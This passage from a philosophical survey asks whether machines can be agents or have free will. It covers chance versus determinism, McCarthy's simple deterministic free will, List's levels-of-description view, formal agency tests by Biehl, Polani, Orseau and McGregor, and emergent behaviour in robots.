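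They add that the robot doesn't calculate a probability and then flip a coin, which would let something external make its decision. They also doubt that a replay is well defined for an agent in constant contact with its surroundings, since a cosmic ray might strike the agent in one replay and miss it in another.

The point about cosmic rays is weak. Van Inwagen can start every replay from the state of the whole universe, and a ray that then arrives by chance only adds more luck. The point about coins holds at best for larger networks. In the simplest version of the game with the doors, activity passes from the arrow to the movement in one hop, so a robot with weights of 3 and 1 in effect tosses a weighted coin.

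The appeal to the robot's history is better, because it explains why the robot moves left three times in four and gives a reason to count the movement as the robot's own. But it doesn't explain why the robot moves right on a given occasion, since the robot has the same memory whichever way it moves. Briegel and Müller accept that nothing explains why one hop occurred rather than another. Their model therefore shows that a system can contain chance and still be an agent, but not that chance gives the agent more control.

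Suppose an engineer replaces the robot's source of chance with a pseudo-random generator. The memory, the weights and the history they record would be the same. Briegel and Müller accept that the robot would behave similarly in most situations, and in a footnote they ask how anyone could design a test to tell the two kinds of robot apart. They also note that simulations on a standard computer use pseudo-random numbers, so the published learning results presumably came from deterministic robots.

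Briegel and Müller reply that a deterministic layer beneath the hops wouldn't help anyone understand what the robot does. They are right, but a quantum layer wouldn't help either, because the weights explain the robot's behaviour whichever source selects the hops.

The robot with the generator lacks an open future, since its full state and its inputs fix its moves. Anyone who accepts Steward's argument will conclude that the robot settles nothing, but the learning model adds no support for that conclusion.

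Briegel and Müller have stated their claim in weaker and stronger forms. Müller and Briegel (2018), in *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism*, aim only to show that free agency is compatible with indeterminism. In a 2012 paper that Brembs (2013) quotes, Briegel granted that quantum mechanics may not be needed to understand the model, but called it a "safeguard" of true indeterminism. Schmidtke (2025), in *Can a quantum system have agency?*, reports that Briegel and Müller's book *Projective Simulation in Action* treats quantum indeterminism as key to genuine agency. The model supports the 2018 claim, but the stronger claim needs a separate argument against determinism.

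*The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz, 2016) uses the same model to argue that an agent can acquire the control it needs over what it does only by learning. The designers choose the robot's starting weights and its learning rule, but its later weights depend on what happened to it, so the designers gradually hand over control. Räz's conclusion doesn't depend on chance, and he notes that the model can run in a deterministic or an indeterministic world. He accepts the implication that a newborn baby is not yet an agent.

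### Choosing by comparing results

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought a deterministic machine could make choices. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2002) divides a decision into two stages. The machine first works out which actions are available and what each would lead to, then selects the action whose result it prefers.

His example is a man called greedy John, who prefers any situation in which he is richer. Write *Result*(*a*, *s*) for the situation that follows if John does *a* in situation *s*. Action *A*₁ would leave him with $2 million and *A*₂ with $1 million. The rule for choosing is

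*Choose*(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if he prefers *Result*(*a*₁, *s*) to *Result*(*a*₂, *s*), and otherwise *a*₂.

John therefore does *A*₁, and nothing else could have happened. But to decide, he had to use a theory in which both actions were possible. The theory describes what would follow from each action but not which one will occur. The situations in it, which John uses to decide, are far less detailed than full states of the world. McCarthy thought this process captures the most basic feature of human free will, and he invited readers who disliked the term "free will" to call it imitation free will.

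On this account, the internal process matters as well as the behaviour. A program that plays noughts and crosses by comparing moves has simple free will, but one that looks up the same moves in a table does not, even though no opponent could tell them apart. McCarthy also excluded reflexes such as blinking, which protects the eye without comparing results. Someone deciding whether to push through a thorny bush, however, may weigh the danger to her eyes against the time she would save.

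He proposed an experiment to test whether apes compare results. An ape moves a lever that pushes a prize off a shelf to the left or the right, and six adjustable baffles then deflect it towards the ape or a rival. The baffles have 64 possible arrangements. If an ape learned on 32 of them and then succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that the ape could predict where the prize would go.

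McCarthy's test gives almost the opposite verdicts to those of people who require chance. Greedy John passes, although his future is fixed. The basic door-guarding robot fails even with a radioactive source inside it, because it goes straight from an arrow to a movement without comparing anything. The version that checks its tags comes closer to passing, since it can reject a movement because of a remembered reward.

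Steward could answer that imagining two actions isn't the same as being able to do either. That is true, and McCarthy's theory doesn't give John the ability to do *A*₂ in his exact circumstances. But the theory does explain why deliberation has a point in a deterministic world. John gets the $2 million because he compared the results, and a version of him that skipped the comparison might not get it.

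### Fixed physics and open choices

Christian List argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) that an agent must really have several actions open to it, not just imagine them, and that this is possible even if its physics is deterministic. Suppose a thirsty woman is standing at a café counter. Two physical states, P1 and P2, fit that description and differ only in details such as which neurons are firing. P1 leads to Q1, in which she orders tea, and P2 leads to Q2, in which she orders coffee.

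- Physical level: P1 → Q1, and P2 → Q2
- Agent level: "thirsty at the counter" → "orders tea" or "orders coffee"

List describes a system in which each physical state has exactly one successor but the agent-level state has two possible successors. He concludes that a system can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another. In his view, free will requires alternatives only at the level where we describe beliefs, goals and actions.

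The obvious objection is that this only redescribes ignorance. If the woman is in P1, she will order tea. Calling coffee possible may mean only that someone who doesn't know her physical state can't rule it out. The visible state of the lamp driven by a hidden counter also left its next state open, but nobody would say that the lamp had a choice.

List answers that if the best explanation of a system refers to options, we have reason to believe that the options are real, just as the success of physics gives us reason to believe in gravity and electromagnetism. Economists and political scientists explain what people do by supposing that people have options, evaluate them and pick one. We have no such reason to believe that the lamp has options, because the counter explains its behavior better.

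He adds that physical details are often the wrong causes to cite. When he raises his arm to vote "yes", his intention makes the difference. He wouldn't have raised his arm without it, and given that intention, he would still have raised it if the circumstances had been slightly different. The exact state of his brain is too specific to play this role, since many other states would have produced the same vote.

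This answers part of the objection. Which physical states count as being thirsty at a counter doesn't depend on what anyone knows, and even an observer who knew that the woman was in P1 could learn something from an explanation in terms of her wants. But it doesn't show that the woman, in P1, could have ordered coffee, and Steward and her critics disagree about whether she needs that ability to be an agent. The possibilities List describes also depend on his claim about explanation, because a coarse description can leave the future open without any agency, as it does for the lamp. His view is therefore closer to Dennett's than it first appears, and it would be unaffected if P1 led to Q1 by chance instead of by a rule.

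List doesn't see predictability as a problem either. He dislikes alcohol and always orders non-alcoholic drinks in restaurants. His friends can predict this, but he still regards the order as his choice.

### Which machines would qualify?

List applies three conditions to AI systems. A system must pursue goals based on something like beliefs and desires, have alternative actions open to it, and have goals and representations that make a difference to what it does. He thinks some AI systems may meet all three. He cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode positions in space and time, which suggests that the models represent the world. He also imagines a military drone that patrols a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody specified in advance. On his account, the drone could have free will without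 being conscious or morally responsible.

List doesn't attribute free will to a chess computer, although McCarthy did. In his view, we can explain the computer equally well without mentioning choice, by using a transition function on the positions of the board. He would attribute free will to a system only if describing it as a chooser explained it better than any such rule. If an AI system were so complex that we couldn't in practice explain it without referring to goals, he would treat it as he treats a human being.

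So for List, a transition function counts against agency only if people can use it to explain the system. This makes complexity important in a way that chance is not, but it also raises a difficulty with his chess computer example. Under the simple rule, the computer moves to whichever position scores highest by its own objective function. List admits in a footnote that someone might say this rule still describes a choice. Without the objective function, an explanation would have to specify the move for each of an astronomical number of positions, which would be infeasible by his own standard.

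### Organisms that produce themselves

Some biologists think that neither chance nor complexity separates living agents from machines. Johannes Jaeger argues that organisms differ from algorithms because they have to keep producing and maintaining themselves. Keith Farnsworth applies a similar idea to robots, writing in a passage List quotes that their main impediment to free will is "their lack of being a Kantian whole". The parts of a Kantian whole exist by means of one another and for the sake of the whole, as a heart and a liver do in an animal. A factory makes a robot's motors and battery, and the robot can't replace them itself.

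On this view, adding a Geiger tube to a robot would not bring it closer to agency. A machine that built and repaired itself might qualify even if it followed a fixed rule. The view gives a plausible account of where an animal's goals come from, because an animal that stops maintaining itself dies. It is less clear why a system must have made its own parts to act towards a goal. A person with an artificial heart still acts, and a robot that someone else built and instructed may find its way round an obstacle to reach a charging point.

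## Do formal definitions of agency depend on what the observer can compute?

Researchers in artificial life and machine learning have tried to define agency precisely enough to test whether a system has it. Under some of their definitions the result is the same for every observer, while under others it depends on what the observer knows, remembers or can calculate.

### Acting inside a fixed rule

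Unlike a stone, an agent makes things happen. Biehl and Polani, in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017), point out a difficulty with this distinction. In the Game of Life, the rule for the cells fixes everything that happens, so no pattern of cells can make anything happen that wouldn't have happened anyway. Adding chance doesn't remove the difficulty. Biehl and Polani state it for systems in which a table of probabilities, the transition matrix, governs every step, and nothing inside such a system can change the table.

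Their solution is to compare possible histories. The theorist first decides which patterns count as entities. One example is a glider, a small group of cells that travels across the Game of Life grid. An entity performs an action at time *t* if there is another possible history that meets three conditions:

- At *t*, an entity in the other history occupies the same cells.
- At *t*, everything outside the two entities is identical.
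- At *t* + 1, the two entities differ.

Any observer inside the system is part of the entity's surroundings, so her state, including her memory, is the same in both histories. She therefore can't tell which future is coming.

This definition doesn't require genuine chance, because the two entities may already differ at *t*. For example, suppose the surroundings of the counter that cycles through 0, 1 and 2 are a lamp that it lights at 0. While the lamp is dark, the counter may be at 1 and about to move to 2, or at 2 and about to move to 0, so it performs an action even though it has a transition function. While the lamp is lit, the counter can only be at 0 and about to move to 1, so it performs no action.

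The definition requires more than one possible history. In a deterministic system, histories can differ only if their starting states differ. If the counter could only have started at 0, there would be no other history to compare, and it would never act.

For an agent with memory *M* in an environment *E*, Biehl and Polani prove that actions are possible exactly when

*H*(*M*ₜ₊₁ | *E*ₜ) > 0.

The left-hand side is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the agent's next state for someone who knows the present environment. If the counter's three starting positions are equally likely, the lamp is dark two thirds of the time. There is one bit of uncertainty when the lamp is dark and none when it is lit, so the average is 2/3 of a bit.

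If an observer beside the box remembers the lamp's previous reading, her memory is part of the surroundings, and it differs between positions 1 and 2. The counter therefore no longer performs actions, even though nothing inside it has changed.

The observer's computing power makes no difference under this definition, because only the information in the robot's surroundings matters, whether or not anyone can use it. Suppose a pseudo-random generator chooses all of a robot's moves. A clock on the wall shows how many steps the generator has taken, and a card beside it gives the seed in a code that nobody can break. The surroundings then determine the robot's next move, so by this definition the robot performs no actions, even though nobody can predict what it will do.

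By the same definition, an event independent of everything else, as radioactive decay may be, counts as an action. Biehl and Polani find this counterintuitive. They expect a sensible choice of entities, or a future definition of goals, to exclude such events, but they admit that random number generators can be useful for achieving goals.

Two years earlier, *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness* (Biehl and Polani, 2015) defined both terms using a single observer's record. She sees an apparent action when the same observation, with her memory in the same state, leads to different results on two occasions. She measures apparent goal-directedness by how much a compression program such as gzip shortens the record. A particle jostled by water molecules shows apparent actions but hardly any goal-directedness. A thrown ball's path compresses well, but an observer who remembers its previous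 position sees no apparent actions, because she can work out where it will go from two positions. A thief trying combinations on a safe shows both, since each attempt starts from the same position and leads to a new combination, and he never repeats one.

On this version, what the observer can compute matters. Gzip can't shorten the output of a good pseudo-random generator, but someone who knows the program and its seed can record those two things instead of the whole output. She still wouldn't call the generator an agent, because she can predict it and so sees no apparent actions. The problem is that the thief also stops counting as an agent once she learns the order in which he tries combinations, although he still wants to open the safe.

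### Devices and agents

Dennett's stances suggest a different test, which asks whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a mechanical rule does. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps its inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it tries to maximise. An observer who starts with no preference between the two can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. After inputs *x* and outputs *y*, the probability that the system is an agent is

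*P*(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*_g(*y* | *x*) / (*M*_g(*y* | *x*) + *M*_d(*y* | *x*)).

Here *M*_d is the probability that a device would produce those outputs, averaged over all the devices the observer considers, and *M*_g is the same average over agents with different goals. An agent takes one of its best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the observer averages over the possible values of ε.

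Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in the cell ahead, which gives 24 possible situations. With four possible moves in each, there are 4^24 (about 2.8 × 10^14) deterministic devices. An agent heads for one of the balloons. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of *M*_d and *M*_g, so a lower score means a better explanation.

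| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 that it is an agent. The clumsy route is even stronger evidence of agency, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple device would be unlikely to get there.

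Random movement did not count as agency. The device description was more probable, at 0.92, but both descriptions scored worse than treating each move as an equally likely choice among four directions, which would have scored 100 × ln 4, or 138.6.

The triangle that changed goals shows how much the answer depends on which descriptions the observer considers. The agent score is 30.3 if the observer considers agents that may switch goals along the way, but 92.1 if the observer allows each agent only one goal. In the second case, the device explanation fits better.

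The observer's computing power can affect the test through the weights she gives to different devices. In the ideal version, a device whose shortest description takes ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), however slowly it runs. A device's description can then include a general program for working out the best action for any goal. Adding that program takes a fixed number of bits, so the agent description's advantage over the device description can never exceed that number. If the observer also penalises slow programs, the advantage can be much larger. Orseau and colleagues suggest that the weights could also reflect the observer's own computing limits and background knowledge.

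One example is the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it consists mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the description "it wants to win" is short.

### What a hidden tie-breaker costs

Suppose a chess program often finds two equally good moves and uses a hidden pseudo-random generator to choose between them. If a position has 32 legal moves, an observer needs five bits to identify the chosen one. She needs only one bit if she knows that the program plays to win and can work out the two best moves. The one-bit figure matches the rule Orseau and colleagues use, in which an agent divides its probability evenly among equally good actions.

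She could also save that bit by describing the generator. Let *G* be the number of bits needed to state the goal, and *K* the number needed to specify the generator and its seed. If the generator takes 200 bits and the seed 128, *K* is 328.

| Description | Bits for 500 moves |
|---|---|
| A list of the moves | 2,500 |
| The goal, with ties left to chance | *G* + 500 |
| The goal, with the generator and its seed | *G* + 328 |

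Treating the ties as random adds one bit to the description per tie, while naming the generator adds *K* bits once. The description with the generator therefore becomes shorter after about *K* ties. By the 500th tie it is 172 bits shorter, and an observer who weights descriptions by 2^(−length) will favour it by 2^172 to 1.

To use this description, she has to find the generator and its seed. Without opening the program, she would have to search up to 2^128 seeds, which is far beyond any real computer. For her, each tie will still take one bit to record, as it would for every observer if a Geiger tube settled the ties. A rule therefore does differ from chance, but only an observer with enormous computing power or access to the code can use that difference. The goal shortens the list by 2,000 − *G* bits either way, so the argument for calling the program an agent doesn't depend on how the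 ties are settled.

The test that Orseau and colleagues propose needs care if winning is the only goal on the observer's list. No agent description then includes the generator, but a device description can include the whole chess program, including the generator. After enough ties, the test will favor the device description, and she will stop calling the program an agent merely because she has worked out how it breaks ties. She can avoid this by adding another goal to the list: to win with a very slight preference for whichever move the generator picks. An agent with that goal also makes every move in the record.

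### Goals and beliefs from behaviour alone

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, suppose that a theorist knows a system's entire policy, meaning how likely it is to give each output after any history of inputs and outputs. She knows nothing about its inner workings. She imagines an environment, which needn't resemble the system's real one, and a success signal that the system can't see. If no other policy has a better chance of at least one success in that environment, she may treat the system as if it believed it was there and wanted to succeed.

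Every system has some interpretation of this kind, because the theorist can always imagine an environment where the system succeeds whatever it does, so every policy is equally good. She could instead require an environment where the system's policy is the only best one. In the companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo prove that such an environment exists if and only if the policy is deterministic.

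A random policy fails because it is never the only best one. Suppose a robot goes left with probability 3/4 and right with probability 1/4. Its chance of success is a weighted average of the chances for going left and going right. If one direction is better, the robot would do better to go that way every time. If the two are equally good, always going left does just as well as mixing. A deterministic policy can be the only best one, because the theorist can imagine an environment where any departure from it immediately makes success impossible.

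A transition function therefore makes a formal difference, but the theorem gives little reason to think that agents must be deterministic. It applies equally to a stone, which the theorist can describe as believing that it must do what it does. As McGregor and colleagues admit, such a belief would rarely if ever help to explain a real agent. The result also depends on how the theorist describes the system. A chess program with a known seed has a deterministic policy. If the theorist instead describes a batch of such programs with different seeds, the policy for the batch is random, even though each program follows a fixed rule.

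The result can change when the agent has limited memory. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver must leave a motorway at the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always turns off, he leaves at the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he turns off with probability *p* each time, he succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at *p* = 1/2. So the only optimal policy without memory is a random one.

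A pseudo-random generator in the driver's head would break the rules of this puzzle because its changing internal state would be a memory. With one bit of memory, he could count the exits and succeed every time. He could glance at a flickering street lamp instead, and it wouldn't matter whether a rule or genuine chance made it flicker.

For systems without such limits, McGregor and colleagues also find that the theorist can always update the ascribed beliefs by Bayes' rule, provided she assumes that the system hasn't yet succeeded. Suppose a robot's first move succeeds nine times out of ten. If it succeeds, the robot lands in a room where button A would bring a second success. If it fails, the robot lands in a room that looks the same, but where only button B works. A robot that needs just one success should press B, as if it believed its first move had failed, even though that move probably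 succeeded.

McGregor and colleagues think their results challenge attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour, such as Orseau and colleagues' test. The test can answer this challenge because it gives complicated goals less weight, so a goal such as "do exactly this" has no advantage over listing the behaviour if stating it takes as many bits. McGregor and colleagues' own framework cannot rank interpretations, but they suspect that a theory of agents with limited resources would provide a way to do so.

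Roger Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator, such as a thermostat, must be a model of the system it regulates. Critics pointed to machines that do their job with no apparent model, such as small vehicles whose light sensors are wired straight to their motors. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, though the observer supplies these beliefs and they may be trivial.

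### Beliefs in the machinery

An observer who can see inside a system can apply a stricter test. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that she knows all its internal states and how they change, which they call a strong assumption. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent seeks rewards in a world whose state it can't fully see.) The observer proposes an interpretation map ψ, which assigns to each internal state *m* a set of probabilities for the hidden states of such a world. The interpretation must pass two checks:

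- When an input moves the machine from *m* to *m*′, the beliefs ψ(*m*′) must be the ones that Bayes' rule gives for someone who held ψ(*m*) and received that input.
- The machine's output in state *m* must be the best action for someone with the beliefs ψ(*m*).

Their example is a machine whose state is a number *m* between 0 and 1. The observer reads *m* as the machine's probability that a hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine takes action 1 if *m* is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. From *m* = 0.5, it takes action 2, and if it then receives input 1, its rule gives

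*m*′ = 9/5 − 72/(5*m* + 60) = 0.648.

The observer can compare this with the result from Bayes' rule. In the imagined world, starting from even odds, action 2 leads to hidden state 1 with probability 0.45. Input 1 has a probability of 0.9 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2. After input 1, the updated probability of state 1 is (0.9 × 0.45) / (0.9 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55), which is also 0.648.

A machine can qualify as an agent under Biehl and Virgo's definition even if its transition function fits on one page and anyone with a pocket calculator can predict it. The definition therefore doesn't depend on the observer's ignorance or computing limits. A suitable interpretation may be hard to find, but whether one exists depends only on the machine. The beliefs that the interpretation attributes to the machine can be wrong about its real surroundings, because the test requires only that they be consistent.

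A drawback of Biehl and Virgo's definition is that it excludes anything that only approximates Bayes' rule or sometimes picks a second-best action, which presumably rules out every animal. They offer it as one definition of agency among others.

### Agency that fades as the observer improves

A chess player facing a much stronger opponent can predict that she will lose, even though she can't predict the opponent's next move. The AI researcher Abram Demski calls this kind of agency Vingean, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict anyone smarter than oneself. In Demski's version, Bob thinks that Alice knows everything he knows and perhaps more. He can't work out what she will do, so he reasons from her goals and expects her to do at least as well as she would by following the best plan he can think of.

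Bob has little need to track Alice's beliefs separately, because he doesn't think she is mistaken about anything. If she wants cheese and turns left, he concludes that there is probably cheese on the left. If Bob becomes cleverer than Alice, he can start to predict her individual moves and mistakes, and her Vingean agency fades. At the extreme, he can predict everything she does without thinking about her goals.

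Vingean agency therefore depends on what the observer can compute, but Demski presented it as only one notion of agency among several. His ant example shows why it needn't settle whether something is an agent. Someone who knows how ants find food in a kitchen sees little Vingean agency in them, but may still save effort by assuming that they will find it. Similarly, an observer with unlimited computing power could predict a helium balloon's rise from the motion of every molecule, without using the concept of density, but the balloon would still be less dense than the air.

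*Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggests that in many cases agency may just be the observer's inability to explain and predict what something does. A misbehaving computer can seem hostile to its user, while the programmer sees only a bug. Characters in a video game seem less like agents as the player learns to predict them. The post claims that there is no absolute difference between true and apparent agency.

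Dice are an obvious counterexample, since nobody can predict a fair throw and hardly anyone thinks dice have goals. The author's partial answer is that someone who expects a die to behave randomly can still predict how often each face will come up, while the post is about cases where no useful prediction is possible. A tornado that kept turning towards a person running away from it might seem to have a mind of its own. One commenter replied that a tornado that really did follow someone despite every attempt to escape would show evidence of purpose. But the evidence would be the regular pursuit, which makes the tornado easier to predict.

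The opposite counterexample is harder to answer. The same commenter had written a simulation of a robot that hunts for food particles, and was willing to say it had a limited kind of agency "even though I wrote it and know exactly how it works". The robot reliably finds the food wherever the particles are, and being able to trace each step doesn't remove that pattern, just as it didn't for Dennett's Martians. So failing to predict something is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to be an agent, although it may well explain why people sometimes treat their computers as agents.

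*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) ties agency to the amount of information an observer needs. Under this proposal, knowing the formula an agent optimises isn't enough to predict it, because the observer also needs the whole database of its past experience. This is true of many learning systems, including the robot that guards a row of doors. But it is also true of a spam filter that has learned from millions of messages, so a large database doesn't by itself make something an agent.

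Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, try to separate the system's contribution from the observer's by defining agency in terms of two gaps. The internal gap is between what the system anticipates and what happens to it. The external gap is between how the system works and the observer's model of it. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* responds to rising temperature by turning down the genes it uses for respiration, before the oxygen runs out. If the oxygen stays, the bacterium has an internal gap, regardless of who is watching. The external gap would shrink as the observer's model improved. Since improving that model does not seem to make the bacterium less of an agent, the internal gap seems the better candidate for agency.

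### Choosing a frame

Observers with equal computing power may also disagree about a system's agency because they have made different choices. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs. In their view, whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer has already made.

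The boundary drawn around a person holding a stick might or might not include the stick. Whether a part of a system counts as the source of an action depends on which variables appear in the observer's causal model. Goals are too easy to find, because even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal. A rule that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if adapting means any change in output, but not if it means a change in the rule itself.

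The choice of boundary affects whether an agent has a transition function. Abel and colleagues mention a learning program whose boundary may or may not include its pseudo-random number generator. For a clearer example, suppose a robot's program chooses each move from its sensor readings and the latest count from a Geiger tube. If the observer places the tube outside the boundary, the counts are inputs and the robot has a transition function. If she places it inside, the robot has only a stochastic rule, on the usual reading of quantum physics. The robot is the same under both descriptions, so anyone who thinks agency requires genuine chance must explain why the tube belongs to the agent.

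Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They show convincingly that an observer has to make these choices, but it doesn't follow that every choice is equally good. Speed is also relative to a reference frame, yet once people agree on the frame, they can measure speed and be wrong about it. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose a frame for agency, and suggest that frames might be judged by how well they help to predict or explain the system. If so, an observer's computing power could affect the choice indirectly, since it affects which descriptions she finds useful.

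### Does autonomy imply undecidability?

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, makes a claim that would hold for every observer, however powerful. It is that for any truly autonomous system, some questions about its future behaviour are undecidable, so that no algorithm can answer them in every case. Azadi defines an autonomous agent by three conditions:

- It has internal states that don't depend only on its immediate inputs.
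- Its internal logic helps to determine what it does, so outside stimuli don't fully fix its actions.
- It can read from its environment and write to it.

A very simple robot meets all three. It moves round a ring of eight floor tiles, each black or white, and its memory alternates between "paint" and "skip". On "paint", the robot looks at the tile beneath it, reverses the colour and moves on. On "skip", it just moves on. So it has its own memory, treats identical tiles differently depending on that memory, and both reads and changes its surroundings.

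The robot and its ring have 2 × 8 × 2^8, or 4,096, possible states, so running them for 4,096 steps shows every state they will ever reach. By Azadi's first lemma, all questions about the behaviour of finite machines like this are decidable. The robot is therefore autonomous by Azadi's definition, and everything about its future is decidable.

The proof goes wrong by adding assumptions that aren't in the definition. It assumes that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals, then gives it internal logic that imitates a universal Turing machine, with the environment as the tape. This shows that questions about an agent could be undecidable if it has the right design, enough internal states and an endless environment, but not that this is true of every agent that meets the three conditions. Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited resources, but doesn't restrict the theorem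 to that case.

A separate problem is that Azadi's definition of computational irreducibility measures the length of a program, while the argument depends on how long the result takes to compute. The definition requires the shortest program that produces a process's output from its input to be about as long, in bits, as the number of steps the process takes. But the process's own program produces that output, and it doesn't get longer when it runs for longer. For example, the first million values of Rule 30's centre cell follow from a short program and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write. So no deterministic process whose running time can grow without limit satisfies the definition.

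Undecidability wouldn't be enough for agency in any case. The head of a universal Turing machine has internal states and reads and writes its tape, so it meets Azadi's three conditions. Questions about its future are undecidable, but it needn't be pursuing any goal. Azadi also holds that no artificial system can have genuine agency or autonomy, although the three conditions don't exclude the robot on the tiles.

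Azadi could fix the theorem by defining autonomy to require universal computation and an infinite environment. But then no animal with finitely many possible states in a finite environment would count as autonomous.

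## Why can builders not predict a robot whose parts they understand?

Builders usually know every rule they have put into a robot, but its behaviour also depends on the floor it drives on, the objects it bumps into and its exact starting position, which they know much less about. The roboticist Ronald Arkin discussed this problem in his 1998 book *Behavior-Based Robotics*. A behaviour-based robot runs several simple rules side by side, such as "steer towards the light" and "steer away from obstacles", and a coordination function combines their commands. Arkin pointed out that coordination functions are algorithms and so contain no surprises. He then asked about such robots, "Why can we not predict their behavior exactly?" (quoted in Ronald and Sipper, 2001, *Surprise versus unsurprise*).

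Suppose a light draws a robot forward at 10 centimetres a second, and a wall in front of the light pushes it back more strongly the closer it gets. The coordination function adds the two commands. Where the wall's push also reaches 10 centimetres a second, the sum is zero and the robot stops, although neither rule contains a command to stop. With one wall and one light, the builder can calculate the stopping point. In a furnished room, she would need the position of every chair and the error of every sensor reading. Arkin similarly attributed the difficulty to the robot's relationship with its surroundings, which are hard to model exactly.

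### A test based on surprise

Ronald, Sipper and their colleague Mathieu Capcarrère proposed a test in 1999 for deciding when to call the behaviour of an artificial system emergent. It has three conditions:

- **Design:** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts, in a language L1.
- **Observation:** An observer who fully knows the design describes what the whole system does over time, in a different language, L2.
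- **Surprise:** The link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, so the behaviour surprises her.

For a robot whose program comes from simulated evolution, L1 covers sensor readings and motor commands, while L2 covers behaviour such as following a wall. Because the observer knows the design, her surprise can't come from ignorance of the parts. People are easily surprised, so Ronald and Sipper also ask how hard it is for her to work out the link between L1 and L2. Her surprise fades once she has worked it out.

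They illustrate the test with two imaginary robots. The first is a mail cart that follows lines painted on an office floor. The client wants it to visit certain areas, avoid getting stuck and leave people room to walk. An engineer who understands geometry and has worked with such carts can turn these wishes into a track layout and be confident of the result. The second robot collects rubbish from office floors at night, using a program the engineer evolved. It picks up 72 per cent of the items in tests, and the client is delighted. But the engineer can't fully explain the robot's strange paths in terms of its sensors, motors and program. If the client wants it to work in another building, the engineer can only evolve the program again there.

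The test measures how well the observer understands a robot, not how well she can predict it. She could copy the evolved program to another computer, enter a set of sensor readings and get exactly the motor commands the robot would produce, without knowing why the program works. The mail cart's behaviour surprises nobody, but its builder can't predict to the second when it will reach the last office, because she doesn't know who will be standing in the corridor.

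In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, Ronald and Sipper also imagine a neural network that recognises faces 98.5 per cent of the time in the laboratory but 2.3 per cent of the time at the entrance to a city hall. The engineer discovers that the lighting is different, but she can't explain the failure in terms of the network's neurons and connections. She failed to predict it because she lacked information about the inputs. Even without that explanation, she could have predicted it by running the network on photographs taken at the entrance.

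### Heaps that nobody programmed

Maris and te Boekhorst worked with real robots, called Didabots, in a walled arena scattered with polystyrene cubes. According to the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer, a Didabot normally drives forward. When one of its two sensors, at the front left and front right, detects an obstacle within about 20 centimetres, the robot turns towards the other side. The cubes lie at random at first but gradually collect in clusters, until there are two clusters and some cubes along the walls.

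The clusters form because the robots have a blind spot. A cube directly ahead lies between the two sensors, so neither detects it, and the robot pushes it along until the cube slips off to one side or a sensor detects a second cube. In the second case the robot turns away and leaves the two cubes together, which makes it more likely that a robot will later leave a third one there.

This explanation is short, so by the emergence test the surprise fades quickly. But Pfeifer says that nobody can predict exactly where the Didabots' clusters will form, although one or two are nearly certain if the arena has the right proportions.

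Builders can't predict the robots because small differences they haven't measured can change what the robots do. If a cube lies a few millimetres further to the left, a sensor may detect it, and the robot will turn away instead of pushing it. That changes which cubes the robot meets next and what the other robots find when they arrive. The behaviour doesn't require any genuine chance, but to predict the clusters' positions, the builders would need very precise measurements of every cube, wheel and patch of floor. Computing power is a minor problem, since the program is tiny and simulators can handle a few robots pushing light objects.

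Even the prediction of one or two clusters depends on the surroundings. Pfeifer and Bongard (2006), in *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, list the conditions. The cubes must be light enough to push and neither too large nor too small. The arena needs walls to keep the robots from driving away and a flat floor with suitable friction, so soap on the floor would ruin the result. Someone who had read only the program would have no reason to suspect most of these conditions.

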